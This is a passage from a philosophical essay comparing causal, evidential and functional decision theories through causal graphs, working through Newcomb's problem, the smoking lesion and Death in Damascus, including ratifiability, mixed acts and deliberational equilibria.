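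The predictor's record describes people who choose naturally, and the full graph accounts for it. We remove the arrow into the choice only to calculate what would happen under an intervention. Removing it makes the choice and the prediction independent in the graph, but this doesn't contradict the record, which doesn't cover interventions.

### Treating choice and prediction as one variable

The LessWrong commenter who wanted an arrow from the button to psychopathy treats Newcomb's problem similarly in the thread under *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*. The predictor there, Omega, is never wrong, so the commenter merges the choice and the prediction into one variable with an arrow to the money. Setting this variable to one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and to two-boxing $1,000, so CDT now recommends one-boxing. The commenter suspects that nearly all the confusion about the problem comes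 from asking people for verdicts instead of causal diagrams.

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the choice and the prediction sometimes differ, so they can't be one variable. But an arrow from choice to prediction would have the same effect as merging them. The chance of the million would be 0.99 under do(one box) and 0.01 under do(both boxes), and CDT would give the same values as EDT.

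Even variables that always match in practice can differ under an intervention. In the thread's own forced-hand test, Omega examines a man, concludes that he is a one-boxer and fills the opaque box. Then another being, Mentok, takes control of him and makes him take both boxes. The money is already in place, so he should get $1,001,000, but the merged graph implies that he gets only $1,000.

An opponent of the merged graph describes a version of the problem in which Omega clearly doesn't see the future. All atoms move deterministically, and a million years ago Omega recorded their positions and calculated what the agent would do. Two chains lead from the atoms' initial state, one through Omega's computer to the prediction and the other through the agent's mental processes to her choice. No arrow runs from the choice to the prediction.

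The commenter replies that for an Omega like this, time is just another direction. This relies on the broad sense of "cause" from Paul's case, in which an event's effects can include changes that come before it. If the agent chose differently, the prediction would have to be different too. The commenter says the mathematics of CDT requires counterfactual reasoning but doesn't require causes to come before their effects.

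This is true of the mathematics, since nothing in CDT's formula refers to time. Spohn remarks that nobody has ever doubted that one-boxing would be right if the choice influenced the past. But it doesn't follow from the formula that the choice has such an influence. The commenter adds that if he can alter the initial state of the universe so that he one-boxes, he should, and that if he can't, he has no decision to make. Most people would say that he still has to decide whether to take one box or both.

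The deterministic version also shows a limit of the forced-hand test. In principle, we could find out what an act causes by assigning it to people at random. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that whoever assigns the acts has to be outside the system, so that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. But an Omega that has calculated the whole history of the universe foresees every coin toss, and would have foreseen Mentok too. An experiment in that universe would find the million in front of almost everyone whose coin assigned them to one-boxing, as if their choices had caused it to be there.

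A causal theorist can explain this result by adding an arrow from the initial state of the universe to the coin. To test her graph, she has to imagine a change to the choice that leaves the past unchanged, which no experiment in that universe could produce. In a blog post about an argument of Gallow's, Schwarz discusses the intuition that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Many philosophers think a causal theorist can't comfortably reject this intuition.

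She also needs to be very confident in her graph. CDT averages over the agent's hypotheses about what depends on her act. An arrow from choice to prediction would make one-boxing better by 979,000, while without it two-boxing is better by 1,000. So if she gives the arrow a probability above 1 in 980, even CDT recommends one-boxing.

### Is a new graph a new theory?

Opponents in the thread say that a theory that recommends one-boxing isn't CDT. The commenter answers that solving a decision problem takes two steps, translating the story into mathematics and then calculating. On this view, the merged graph only corrects a mistake that others make in the first step, and using a method correctly doesn't require renaming it. The opponents reply that CDT's founders gave the symbols in its formula a meaning that generations of students have learned, so someone who keeps the symbols but changes their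 meaning has changed the theory.

The commenter's answer works for real mistakes, such as the barometer graph on which pushing the needle changed the air pressure. Anyone who understands what the arrows mean can see what is wrong with that graph. In the deterministic version of Newcomb's problem, both sides agree about every physical event, including when Omega made its prediction and on what basis. They disagree only about whether an earlier event can count as an effect of a later one because the laws of nature connect them. The merged graph therefore changes the meaning of "cause" rather than correcting an error about the story, and a theory on which people should maximise something different should have a different name.

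### Spohn's decision node

Spohn reaches the same verdict as the commenter without changing what "cause" means. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. His new graph separates the act of taking the boxes from the decision behind it, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs, desires and intention that produces the act. Most philosophers use a single variable for both. In Spohn's graph the decision is itself the common cause:

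act ← decision → prediction.

In a graph whose arrows all run forwards in time, an agent who sets her decision influences both the act and the prediction. If the predictor reads decisions with 99 percent accuracy, deciding to one-box is worth 990,000 and deciding to two-box is worth 11,000.

Spohn finds the idea easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and if you have it, you get the money whether or not you then drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, and knowing this seems to stop you from forming the intention tonight. Spohn's answer is to decide before midnight to drink. The decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the money is worth more than a few hours of illness.

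If we leave the decision out of Spohn's graph, we need another way to record that the act and the prediction share a cause. An arrow from prediction to act would match the order of events, but CDT removes arrows into the act, so we would lose this information. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from act to prediction and calls it a "shadow arrow", because it stands for the missing common cause and not for an influence on the past. His shorter graph looks like the merged one, but he can use the full graph to explain why Mentok's victim keeps the million.

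Spohn insists that he is still a causal theorist. He gives weight to a non-causal correlation between an act and something else only when the agent's own decision produces the correlation. He would tell someone with the harmless smoking gene to smoke. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer directly, he would tell her not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

Spohn rules out deciding on one box and then taking both, which would be worth 991,000. On his account, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so if you expect to decide again, you haven't yet decided. The result of the ratifiability test also depends on whether the options are acts or decisions. If they are acts, one-boxing fails by 1,000. If they are decisions, the prediction is an effect of the option and therefore not a state, so one-boxing passes.

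Whether Spohn's graph is accurate depends on when the agent decides, because her decision can cause the prediction only if she makes it before the prediction. In the usual story, she hears about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks commitments can be like that. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

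It is a serious weakness, because someone who discovers an old commitment is only learning what she has already settled. If she finds no commitment, she has to decide now, after the prediction, which is too late for her decision to be the common cause. On an accurate graph, she should then take both boxes.

### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the timing problem by having the agent choose something that doesn't happen at any particular time. They treat her decision process as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an action. The predictor has an accurate model of her, so it can work out what the same function returns. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither influences the other, but both will show 7,336 if they work properly. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation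 subjunctive dependence. The graph is

act ← output of the function → prediction.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent asks which output would have the best results. She imagines her act and the prediction changing together, so one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000.

In the harmless smoking lesion, by contrast, FDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares set the stakes to match Newcomb's problem, with 1,000 for smoking and 1,000,000 for not dying of cancer. A lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's decisions, so the agent imagines it staying the same whatever her decision function returns.

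To show that the two problems differ, they imagine offering a follower of CDT the chance to bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because this would make the million much more likely. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't protect her from cancer. So she has a causal reason to become a one-boxer early, but if she misses the opportunity, CDT advises her to take both boxes.

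Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a new theory, so the objection about names doesn't apply to them. They also say FDT needs no ratification procedure. That isn't an advantage over CDT in Newcomb's problem, because CDT recommends the only ratifiable act there without using such a procedure.

It is harder to say what would make their graph accurate, because nobody can intervene to change the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. If the agent's function returns two-boxing, supposing that it returns one-boxing means supposing something mathematically impossible. We can easily imagine moving a barometer's needle by hand and work out what would stay the same, but it is much less clear what else would be different if a piece of mathematics were different.

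### One graph for three theories

MacDermott and colleagues make this problem more manageable. In their "mechanised" graphs, every ordinary variable has a second variable attached, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's choice is her decision rule. The predictor bases its prediction on what she is like, so an arrow runs from her decision rule to the mechanism for the prediction:

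act ← decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction.

All three theories can use this graph. Under EDT, the agent treats her act as evidence about her rule, and so about the prediction and the money. Under CDT, she sets the act, which removes the arrow from the rule to the act and doesn't change the prediction. Under FDT, she sets the rule, and the prediction changes with it.

An agent's decision rule can be a physical fact about her, such as how her brain is wired or what program she runs, so changing it doesn't require impossible arithmetic. In Newcomb's problem, a version of CDT that chose rules instead of acts would one-box too. MacDermott and colleagues need the more abstract kind of cause only for other cases, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Changing the physical result of compiling one agent's code leaves the other agent the same, while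 changing how that code compiles everywhere changes both. MacDermott and colleagues hold that a causal model must specify how to intervene on each variable, and that the description of this prisoner's dilemma doesn't specify this.

Their analysis also separates two reasons for one-boxing: evidence and commitment. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to take just that box after seeing the money. Under EDT she takes both, because she can already see the contents and her choice gives her no further evidence about them. Under FDT she still one-boxes, because she chooses her rule without taking account of what she sees. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning supported one-boxing in the transparent case too. They were thinking about commitment,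 not evidence, which makes them closer to Spohn than to Jeffrey's original theory.

Here are the five graphs side by side, with q again as the agent's present probability that the million is there:

| Graph | What the agent sets | Chance of the million if she sets it to one-boxing | Chance if she sets it to two-boxing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Her act | q | q | Both boxes |
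| Merged | Her act, and the prediction with it | 0.99 | 0.01 | One box |
| Spohn's | Her decision | 0.99 | 0.01 | One box |
| Functional | The output of her decision function | 0.99 | 0.01 | One box |
| Mechanised, used with CDT | Her act | q | q | Both boxes |
| Mechanised, used with FDT | Her decision rule | 0.99 | 0.01 | One box |

All the graphs except the merged one include some feature of the agent that causes both the act and the prediction, with no arrow between the two. In these graphs, forcing the agent's act would not change whether the million is in the box. Their supporters therefore disagree less about the arrows than about which variable the agent sets when she chooses. A more accurate graph won't settle that question, because the mechanised graph is compatible with both answers.

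### Is choosing an intervention?

So far, CDT has treated an agent's choice as an intervention. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between evidential and causal theorists is misplaced, because it depends on the difference between learning that an event happens and learning that someone has acted to bring it about. Stern quotes their conclusion in *Decision and Intervention* that the two sides share the same normative principles but disagree about the causal process at work when someone decides. Causal theorists think that an intervention occurs, and evidential theorists think that it doesn't.

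On this view, both sides can use EDT's formula. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, shows how by giving the intervention its own variable. For Newcomb's problem, the graph would be

intervention → act ← earlier state → prediction.

Two causes of the same effect are normally independent until you learn about the effect. As long as the agent doesn't yet know what she will do, the causal Markov condition makes her intervention independent of the earlier state and the prediction. The probability of the million given that she intervenes to one-box is q, so EDT's formula now favours taking both boxes by 1,000.

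If every choice is an intervention, the ratifiability condition is redundant. An intervention isn't evidence about the states, so U(B | A) equals U(B), and whichever act CDT ranks highest is ratifiable. But treating choices as interventions doesn't help with the cases that motivated the condition, since it implies that the woman with the boat should sail and Paul should press the button. Ratifiability matters only to agents who think the states may be influencing their choices.

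The predictor's record also creates a difficulty for treating choices as interventions. If choices were interventions, a person's earlier state wouldn't help anyone predict them, but the predictor has predicted people's choices correctly 99 percent of the time. Stern describes how an interventionist can reply that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, so the agent must represent her choice as independent of the other factors even if it isn't. The agent then has two sets of beliefs. She would bet heavily that the predictor is right about her, but she has to ignore this while deliberating. An evidential theorist will ask why she should ignore something she believes when a million dollars is at stake.

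She may also be unsure whether she is intervening. Stern considers such agents in his 2019 paper. He argues that the most natural way of extending Glymour and Meek's framework to them fails, and proposes generalising his own interventionist theory instead. Suppose the agent uses EDT's formula and thinks there is a chance s that her choice isn't an intervention, whichever act she chooses. One-boxing then raises the chance of the million by 0.98s, which is worth 980,000 × s. This exceeds the 1,000 she would gain by taking both boxes if s is more than about 0.001. She therefore favours taking both boxes only if she is at least roughly 99.9 percent sure that she is intervening.

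The causal Markov condition may not support the interventionists' argument as strongly as they hope. Stern notes that it applies within a single causal hypothesis and may not constrain someone who divides her confidence among several. Such a person could treat her own intervention as evidence about which hypothesis is true. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, a short article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, concludes that it isn't clear whether causal graphs give anyone a reason to treat her interventions as evidentially irrelevant to things they don't affect.

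Another problem arises when people already know something about the results of their choices, for instance from a crystal ball. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015) extends Glymour and Meek's approach to these "exotic" cases, but Stern thinks it sometimes gives a causal theorist the wrong answer. In one example, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will choose one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if necessary. Your crystal ball shows that your door will be down tomorrow. If you leave the door alone, the burglar will probably be the one who breaks it down, but if you kick it down yourself, the chance of a burglary is only one in 1,000.

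Kicking the door is therefore very good news, even if your choice is an intervention. But it has no influence on the burglar, so a causal theorist should not hurt her foot by kicking. In this case you do know about an effect of your choice, the broken door, and that knowledge makes its two possible causes, your kick and the burglar, correlated.

Stern treats the broken door as an intervention too, as though something unconnected with you or the burglar were going to break it. Kicking then gives you no evidence about the burglar. He admits that you have no reason to believe this, but justifies the assumption by saying that a genuine choice must be evidentially independent of whatever the agent already has evidence about. He finds a similar idea in a 1929 paper by Frank Ramsey. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defends a version of CDT that, he argues, faces no new threat from foreknowledge.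 Stern's account of the broken door shows that drawing choices as interventions isn't always enough to produce CDT's verdicts, because he also has to add a rule about evidence, much as Joyce added Full Information.

There is some evidence that ordinary people think about their choices this way. Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* reports four experiments testing the theory that people use causal models to decide and treat their own choices as interventions. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind the scenario. A critic of CDT could accept that people reason this way and still think they are making a mistake when they face a predictor.

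### Which theory should we teach?

In Newcomb's problem, Sjölander draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, because a predictor might pick up signs of the theory in the agent's eye movements, body language or brain activity. He draws no arrow from the act to the prediction, since the prediction comes first. He then asks, as he did about smoking, how well a whole population would do if a policymaker got everyone to follow the same theory.

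Let x be the sum in the transparent box and z the sum that may be in the opaque one. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing prediction rises if the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to one-box. Followers of CDT then gain x from the transparent box and lose zΔ on average from the opaque one, so they do better when

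Δ < x/z.

With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001, so people taught CDT will be worse off on average if the teaching makes the predictor expect two-boxing even 0.2 percentage points more often. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate under either theory, Δ is 0.98, and followers of EDT average $990,000 while followers of CDT average $11,000. His personal decision theory also recommends two-boxing, and it does no better than CDT if the predictor treats followers of both alike.

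The result depends on how the predictor works. If it uses only age, sex and education, teaching people a new theory won't affect its predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. For FDT, such a predictor resembles the smoking lesion more than a second calculator, because it doesn't model anyone's reasoning. A record of 99 percent accuracy isn't enough to tell which kind of predictor it is.

But the policymaker acts before the prediction, while the agent acts after it. Sjölander's calculation shows which theory people would be better off holding when the predictor examines them. A causal theorist can accept that result, recommend that schools teach one-boxing, and still take both boxes when her turn comes.

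### Learning which arrows to draw

Armstrong's *ACDT*, a proposal on LessWrong, would let an agent learn the graph from experience. The agent starts as a CDT agent and removes the arrows into its decision. It then considers adding arrows from the decision to any other variable, including earlier ones, and finds which graph best predicts what happens. Armstrong takes no position on what the extra arrows represent. If the agent has played Newcomb's game several times and tried both options, it will find a graph with an arrow from decision to prediction more accurate and will one-box.

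Armstrong argues that defenders of CDT cannot object to the extra arrows as arbitrary, since removing the others was just as arbitrary. The agent's record does raise a problem for CDT. If the agent's choices were interventions and the common-cause graph were right, it would find the million equally often after one-boxing and after two-boxing. Instead, it finds the million 99 times in 100 after one-boxing and once in 100 after two-boxing. The agent has to conclude either that its choices are not interventions or that they influence the prediction.

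But adding an arrow isn't always the right response. The woman with the barometer would find in her diary that storms were much rarer after she pushed the needle up. By this method, she would add an arrow from pushing to the weather and start scratching the dial again. She could correct the mistake by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to push, because storms would then be equally common either way. In Newcomb's problem, the same experiment would remove the arrow only if the predictor couldn't foresee how the coin would land.

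Armstrong also applies the method to XOR blackmail. He expects the agent to learn, after enough letters, that paying affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites, and then to refuse to pay. He admits that the method is slow and clumsy. An agent that has only watched others play must first learn that their results are relevant to its own graph, and an agent that never finds out how its choices turned out can't test the extra arrows. Its designers could speed up the learning by giving it suitable prior beliefs about predictors, but they would then have to decide for themselves which graph is accurate.

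## Death in Damascus: when no option is ratifiable

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by a thousand dollars whatever the predictor has done. Death in Damascus also involves a predictor, but the better act is always the one he didn't predict. Gibbard and Harper introduced the case in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), where they also presented their version of CDT. Somerset Maugham had used the story behind it in a 1933 play, and other versions go back at least to the ninth century.

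A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for him tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night, but Death knocks on his door there the next day. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see the man there because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper turn this into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in at the appointed time. The man knows he has an appointment tomorrow, but not where. He would take being in either city as strong evidence that the book names it.

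In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) supposes that Death's surprise makes the man confident that the book says Aleppo. Staying in Damascus then looks safer. But once he expects to stay, he must conclude that the book probably says Damascus, which makes Aleppo look safer.

### Adding the cost of a camel

If the cities are equally good and the book is infallible, EDT treats the two options as equally bad, as Solomon points out. The theories differ more clearly if leaving lowers the man's utility. In the following example, survival is worth 1 and death 0, leaving Damascus subtracts 0.1, and the book is right 90 percent of the time wherever the man goes.

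| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1 |
| Leave | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The ratifiability test gives these expected utilities:

| | Supposing he stays (chance that the book says Damascus 0.9) | Supposing he leaves (chance that the book says Damascus 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of staying | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of leaving | 0.8 | 0 |

Whether he supposes that he stays or that he leaves, the other act looks better, so neither is ratifiable and the ratifiability rule excludes both. EDT assigns 0.1 to staying and 0 to leaving, so it recommends staying.

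Under CDT, the answer depends on d, the man's present probability that the book says Damascus. Staying is worth 1 − d and leaving is worth d − 0.1. These are equal when d is 0.55, and both acts are then worth 0.45. If s is his probability of staying, he reaches that belief when

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.55,

which gives s = 0.5625. So if he deliberates as Mary did about shooting, he ends up 56.25 percent confident that he will stay and 55 percent confident that the book says Damascus.

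### Why only one in ten survive

At this equilibrium, the man values each act at 0.45, but only 10 percent of people who make either choice survive. We can see how both figures arise by imagining 1,600 men in his position:

| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo | Total | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 810 | 90 | 900 | 90 |
| Leave | 70 | 630 | 700 | 70 |
| Total | 880 | 720 | 1,600 | 160 |

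Suppose a sandstorm unexpectedly kept all 1,600 men in Damascus. The 720 whose books said Aleppo would live, so the average utility would be 0.45. If bandits carried everyone to Aleppo instead, 880 would live, and the average would again be 0.45 after subtracting 0.1 for leaving. CDT's figure is therefore correct for interventions. But when the men choose for themselves, only 160 live, and the average utility is about 0.056.

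The man can consistently believe both that he has a 10 percent chance of surviving and that he would have a 55 percent chance if something outside the story put him in Aleppo. A causal theorist can say that he is simply unlucky to have Death after him, just as a two-boxer is unlucky to face an empty box. But this comparison helps the causal theorist less than it seems to, because the two-boxer couldn't have done better by taking one box, while 630 of the 700 men who leave would have lived if they had stayed.

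### Leaving it to chance

William Harper suggested in 1986 that the man could choose a mixed act, a plan to perform each available act with a certain probability. He might toss a coin or randomise internally. Armendt explains that a 50-50 mixture is ratifiable in the even version of the case, although neither staying nor leaving is. If the man expects to randomise and thinks the book is equally likely to name either city, he has nothing to gain by choosing one city outright.

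Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, wants such an option for a more general reason. He holds that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions, a principle he names after Edith Piaf's song. On his account, someone performs a mixed act by acting with certain beliefs about what she will do. For example, a man who acts while 56.25 percent confident of staying performs the mixed act that gives staying that probability. Arntzenius says that an ideally rational person would always be in equilibrium, and he treats gradual deliberation as a way of showing that an equilibrium exists.

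Mixed acts come from game theory, where a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose Death is a player who wants to meet the man and doesn't care in which city. In the even version, the only equilibrium is for both to choose their cities at random with equal probability, which is Harper's mixture. Equilibrium is closely linked to ratifiability, because a ratifiable act is a best reply to what the agent would believe about the other player if she chose it. In the published version of *No Regrets*, Arntzenius claims that standard game theory follows from his decision theory under certain conditions.

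The match is less exact when leaving lowers the man's payoff. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, says in a footnote that the man's mixed act in an uneven version is also a Nash equilibrium of a game against Death. With the payoffs just described, this is only half right. Death writes "Damascus" 55 percent of the time, as equilibrium requires, which makes the man indifferent between staying and leaving. But in equilibrium the man has to stay exactly half the time, because if he stayed 56.25 percent of the time, Death would do better to write "Damascus" every time. In the decision problem, he doesn't have to keep Death indifferent, and his 56.25 percent comes from the book's 90 percent reliability.

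### What a mixture is worth

Plommer thinks that Arntzenius calculates the value of mixed acts incorrectly. To illustrate the mistake, he imagines that an animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But suppose you have to bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You are then certain to lose, even though each bet is fair by itself, because Tim is always the same species as Tom.

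A mixed act has the same problem if Death can foresee where the man will actually go. Arntzenius averages the present expected utilities of staying and leaving, which are both 0.45, so the mixture also seems to be worth 0.45. On Plommer's method, each act must have the value it has supposing that the mixture results in that act:

0.5625 × 0.1 + 0.4375 × 0 ≈ 0.056.

This is the average utility of the 1,600 men. A man who has settled on the mixture still values each city at 0.45, so he would prefer either city to the mixture. The mixture is therefore not ratifiable. Plommer proves that no other mixture is ratifiable in cases like this one, where both pure acts are unratifiable and the chance of each state given each act stays fixed.

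The answer changes if Death can foresee only the probabilities in the man's plan. Suppose that when Death foresees the 56.25 percent mixture, he writes "Damascus" 55 percent of the time, independently of where the man ends up. About 49 percent of the men who adopt the mixture then survive, and it really is worth 0.45. None of them could do better by switching to a single city, so the mixture is ratifiable. Plommer thinks this version defeats the point of the story, which is that nobody can cheat Death. Arntzenius's kind of mixed act doesn't seem to help the man cheat Death, because being uncertain where he will go doesn't hide his destination from someone who can predict it.

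### Acting on a tie

Joyce gives the same answer as for Mary, that at equilibrium the man may stay, leave or randomise. Plommer agrees that the man may stay or leave, but rejects randomising in cases where Death foresees the final act, because the mixture is worth 0.056 while staying and leaving are each worth 0.45. He also concludes that rationality can't require ratifiability, because no option here is ratifiable and people can't be obliged to do the impossible.

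A defender of ratifiability could reply that some situations have no rational option. Plommer says that Gibbard and Harper similarly blamed the instability on the oddity of such cases rather than on CDT. Plommer objects that this is little help to someone who wants to know what to do.

Armendt would again say "just pick" once the man sees that he is heading for a tie. This advice is easier to follow than Arntzenius's view, on which the man apparently must have the equilibrium beliefs before he can act rationally. Even in this simple example, he would have to arrive at 55 percent and 56.25 percent.

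According to causal decision theory, the man can break the tie in favour of staying only arbitrarily. He can't use as a reason the fact that people who stay average 0.1 and people who leave average 0, because the two figures rest on different beliefs about the book, as EDT's figures always do. And if he treated the comparison as decisive, he would become confident of staying, and leaving would then look better by 0.7.

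In a variant Schwarz describes, Death predicts the man's choice correctly only 60 percent of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man immediately if he ends up unsure what he will do. If he firmly chooses a city, he has a 40 percent chance of surviving, so it seems he should choose one. But neither choice is ratifiable, and deliberating to equilibrium would leave him undecided, so the sister would kill him. Schwarz thinks decision theory has to cover cases like this because he wants it to explain how to build an ideal agent, but he isn't sure what it should recommend.

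### What the graph leaves open

An accurate graph doesn't remove the instability. Khan describes the man's choice and Death's appointment as effects of a common cause, the features of his mind on which Death bases the prediction. Decision theorists sometimes call this the agent's type. The graph is

city ← type → book,

with further arrows from city and book to survival. This graph gives the right formulas for the two acts, 1 − d and d − 0.1, but it doesn't tell the man what d is.

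His value for d depends on what he expects to do. If he is 80 percent confident of staying, he should think the book is 74 percent likely to say Damascus, so leaving is worth 0.64 and staying 0.26. If he is only 20 percent confident of staying, d is 0.26, so leaving is worth 0.16 and staying 0.74. CDT gives him opposite advice in the two cases, even though his graph and his belief about the book's reliability are the same. In Newcomb's problem, the missing probability did not affect CDT's advice.

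Perhaps he could find out his type, as Susan could notice her urge to smoke. If he knew that he was restless and that Death expects restless people to go to Aleppo, he could stay in Damascus and probably live. But if men like him made a habit of this, the book would usually be wrong about them, and by stipulation it is 90 percent reliable about the man given everything he knows when he chooses. Death's prediction must therefore depend on something about him that he can't observe in time. A graph that includes his type is accurate, but he can't use his type to screen off his choice from the book.

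### A coin that Death can't predict

Arif Ahmed has a version in which a merchant offers the man, for a small fee, the result of a coin toss that will decide where he goes. Death can predict whether the man will accept but not how the coin will land. The graph now needs a variable for the coin, and the choice has a third possible value:

type → choice → city ← coin,

with an arrow from type to book, as before.

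In the numerical example, the fair coin is worth

0.5(1 − d) + 0.5(d − 0.1) = 0.45

whatever the book says. If the fee is 0.01, it is worth 0.44. But whatever the man believes about the book, at least one of the cities is worth 0.45 or more, so CDT never recommends paying. Nor is paying ratifiable, because even supposing that he pays, one of the cities looks better than the toss.

Ahmed presents this as a counterexample to CDT, and it is a powerful one. Half of the people who pay the merchant survive, compared with one in ten of those who don't. *Dicing with death*, a blog post, points out in reply that a causal theorist can't resolve to stay in Damascus either, because that resolution makes Aleppo look better. She ends up exactly undecided between the two cities and certain not to toss the coin. This accurately describes what CDT recommends, but it doesn't make refusing the coin any more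 attractive. Death can still predict which city an undecided person will go to, so being undecided isn't equivalent to tossing the coin.

Adding a coin to the graph corrects it only if the man already had an unpredictable coin to toss. Otherwise, it changes the problem by giving him an option he doesn't have. Armendt warns against claiming to solve a problem by adding options, and mentions Paul Weirich's version of the case. In that version, if the man randomises, Death knows and comes to find him wherever he is.

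### A definite answer from a merged graph

On a merged graph, with an arrow from the man's choice to the book, the chance that the book lists Damascus is 0.9 under do(stay) and 0.1 under do(leave). Staying is worth 0.1 and leaving is worth 0, so CDT now recommends staying, which is also ratifiable.

Many people would probably agree that paying for a camel is pointless when Death will most likely be waiting at the other end. But the merged graph gives this answer based on the assumption that going to Aleppo would change an entry Death made weeks ago. The graph therefore fails the forced-hand test, because bandits could carry the man to Aleppo without changing the entry.

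A functional graph gives the same two figures without an arrow pointing back in time. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends functional decision theory but acknowledges that a full version needs an account of logically impossible suppositions and of similarity between algorithms.

### Can deliberation reconcile EDT and CDT?

Simon Huttegger has developed a version of the tickle defence in which the agent gains self-knowledge gradually. An evidential agent raises her probability of whichever act has the higher evidential value. At the same time, she learns more about her own beliefs and desires, which makes her act weaker evidence about the state, until it is no evidence at all. In Newcomb's problem, she always ends up taking both boxes.

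Khan tests this idea on Death in Damascus. Her payoffs are ten times those used here, so they lead to the same comparisons. Let a be the chance that the book says Aleppo given that the agent stays, and b the chance that it says Aleppo given that she leaves. On the smaller scale, the evidential values are

V(stay) = a and V(leave) = 0.9 − b,

so EDT favours staying when a + b is more than 0.9. With a 90 percent reliable book, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, which add up to 1.

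Khan thinks a and b most plausibly move towards each other at the same rate, since the agent has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum remains 1 until they meet at 0.5, so staying is better throughout and the agent becomes certain that she will stay. If the sum had started below 0.9, she would have become certain of leaving. The deliberating causal agent ends up undecided, so the theories still disagree.

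In Newcomb's problem, EDT favours one-boxing only if the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. As the act becomes weaker evidence, this difference shrinks to zero, so the agent must eventually favour two-boxing. In Death in Damascus, EDT's answer depends on the sum of the probabilities that Death is in Damascus given each choice of city. This sum doesn't change when the two probabilities move toward each other at the same rate.

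To make the theories agree, Khan needs two further assumptions. The probabilities must not approach each other by this direct route, and the agent must change her mind about her act at exactly the right speed to arrive at the causal agent's mixture. She finds this forced. (She gives the causal agent's probability of leaving as 0.474. With her payoffs and a 99 percent reliable book it should be about 0.449, but her argument works with either figure.)

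Her comparison is a little unfair to Huttegger, though. In it, the evidential agent's act stops being evidence about the book, while the causal agent's act remains strong evidence. If the causal agent gained the same self-knowledge in the same way, she would also end up thinking that the book was 50 percent likely to say Aleppo. Staying would then be worth 0.5 and leaving 0.4 under both theories. The bigger problem is that perhaps neither agent could gain that self-knowledge. Huttegger allows that deliberation may fail to remove the correlation if the agent thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, and Death seems to be that kind of predictor.

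### The sure-thing principle

Some philosophers, including Gallow in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, think that a decision theory's advice shouldn't change as the agent changes her mind about what she will do. Gallow says that permission to do something isn't real if you lose it as soon as you use it.

In his example with three doors, the first contains $100. The second contains $101 if an infallible predictor expected you to open the third, and nothing otherwise. Opening the third costs you $100. If you think you will probably open the third door, under CDT you should open the second, although everyone who opens it finds it empty.

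Gallow calls a theory stable if it can rank the options using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. EDT is stable, but CDT isn't, because it also uses the agent's probabilities for her own acts. He then proves that stability conflicts with a causal version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if your choice has no influence on whether E is true, and two acts are equally rational if E is false, you can compare them by supposing that E is true.

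We can adapt his proof to the Damascus case. Suppose that travel is free and that, whatever the man does, there is a 20 percent chance of an earthquake in Aleppo tomorrow. If the earthquake happens, he will survive if he is in Damascus and die if he is in Aleppo. If it doesn't, Death's book is infallible.

Without an earthquake, the two cities are perfectly symmetrical, so a stable theory has to rank them equally. With an earthquake, staying is clearly better. By the sure-thing principle, staying is therefore better overall. But consider the expected utilities on each supposition:

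| | Supposing he stays | Supposing he leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.2 | 1 |
| Leave | 0.8 | 0 |

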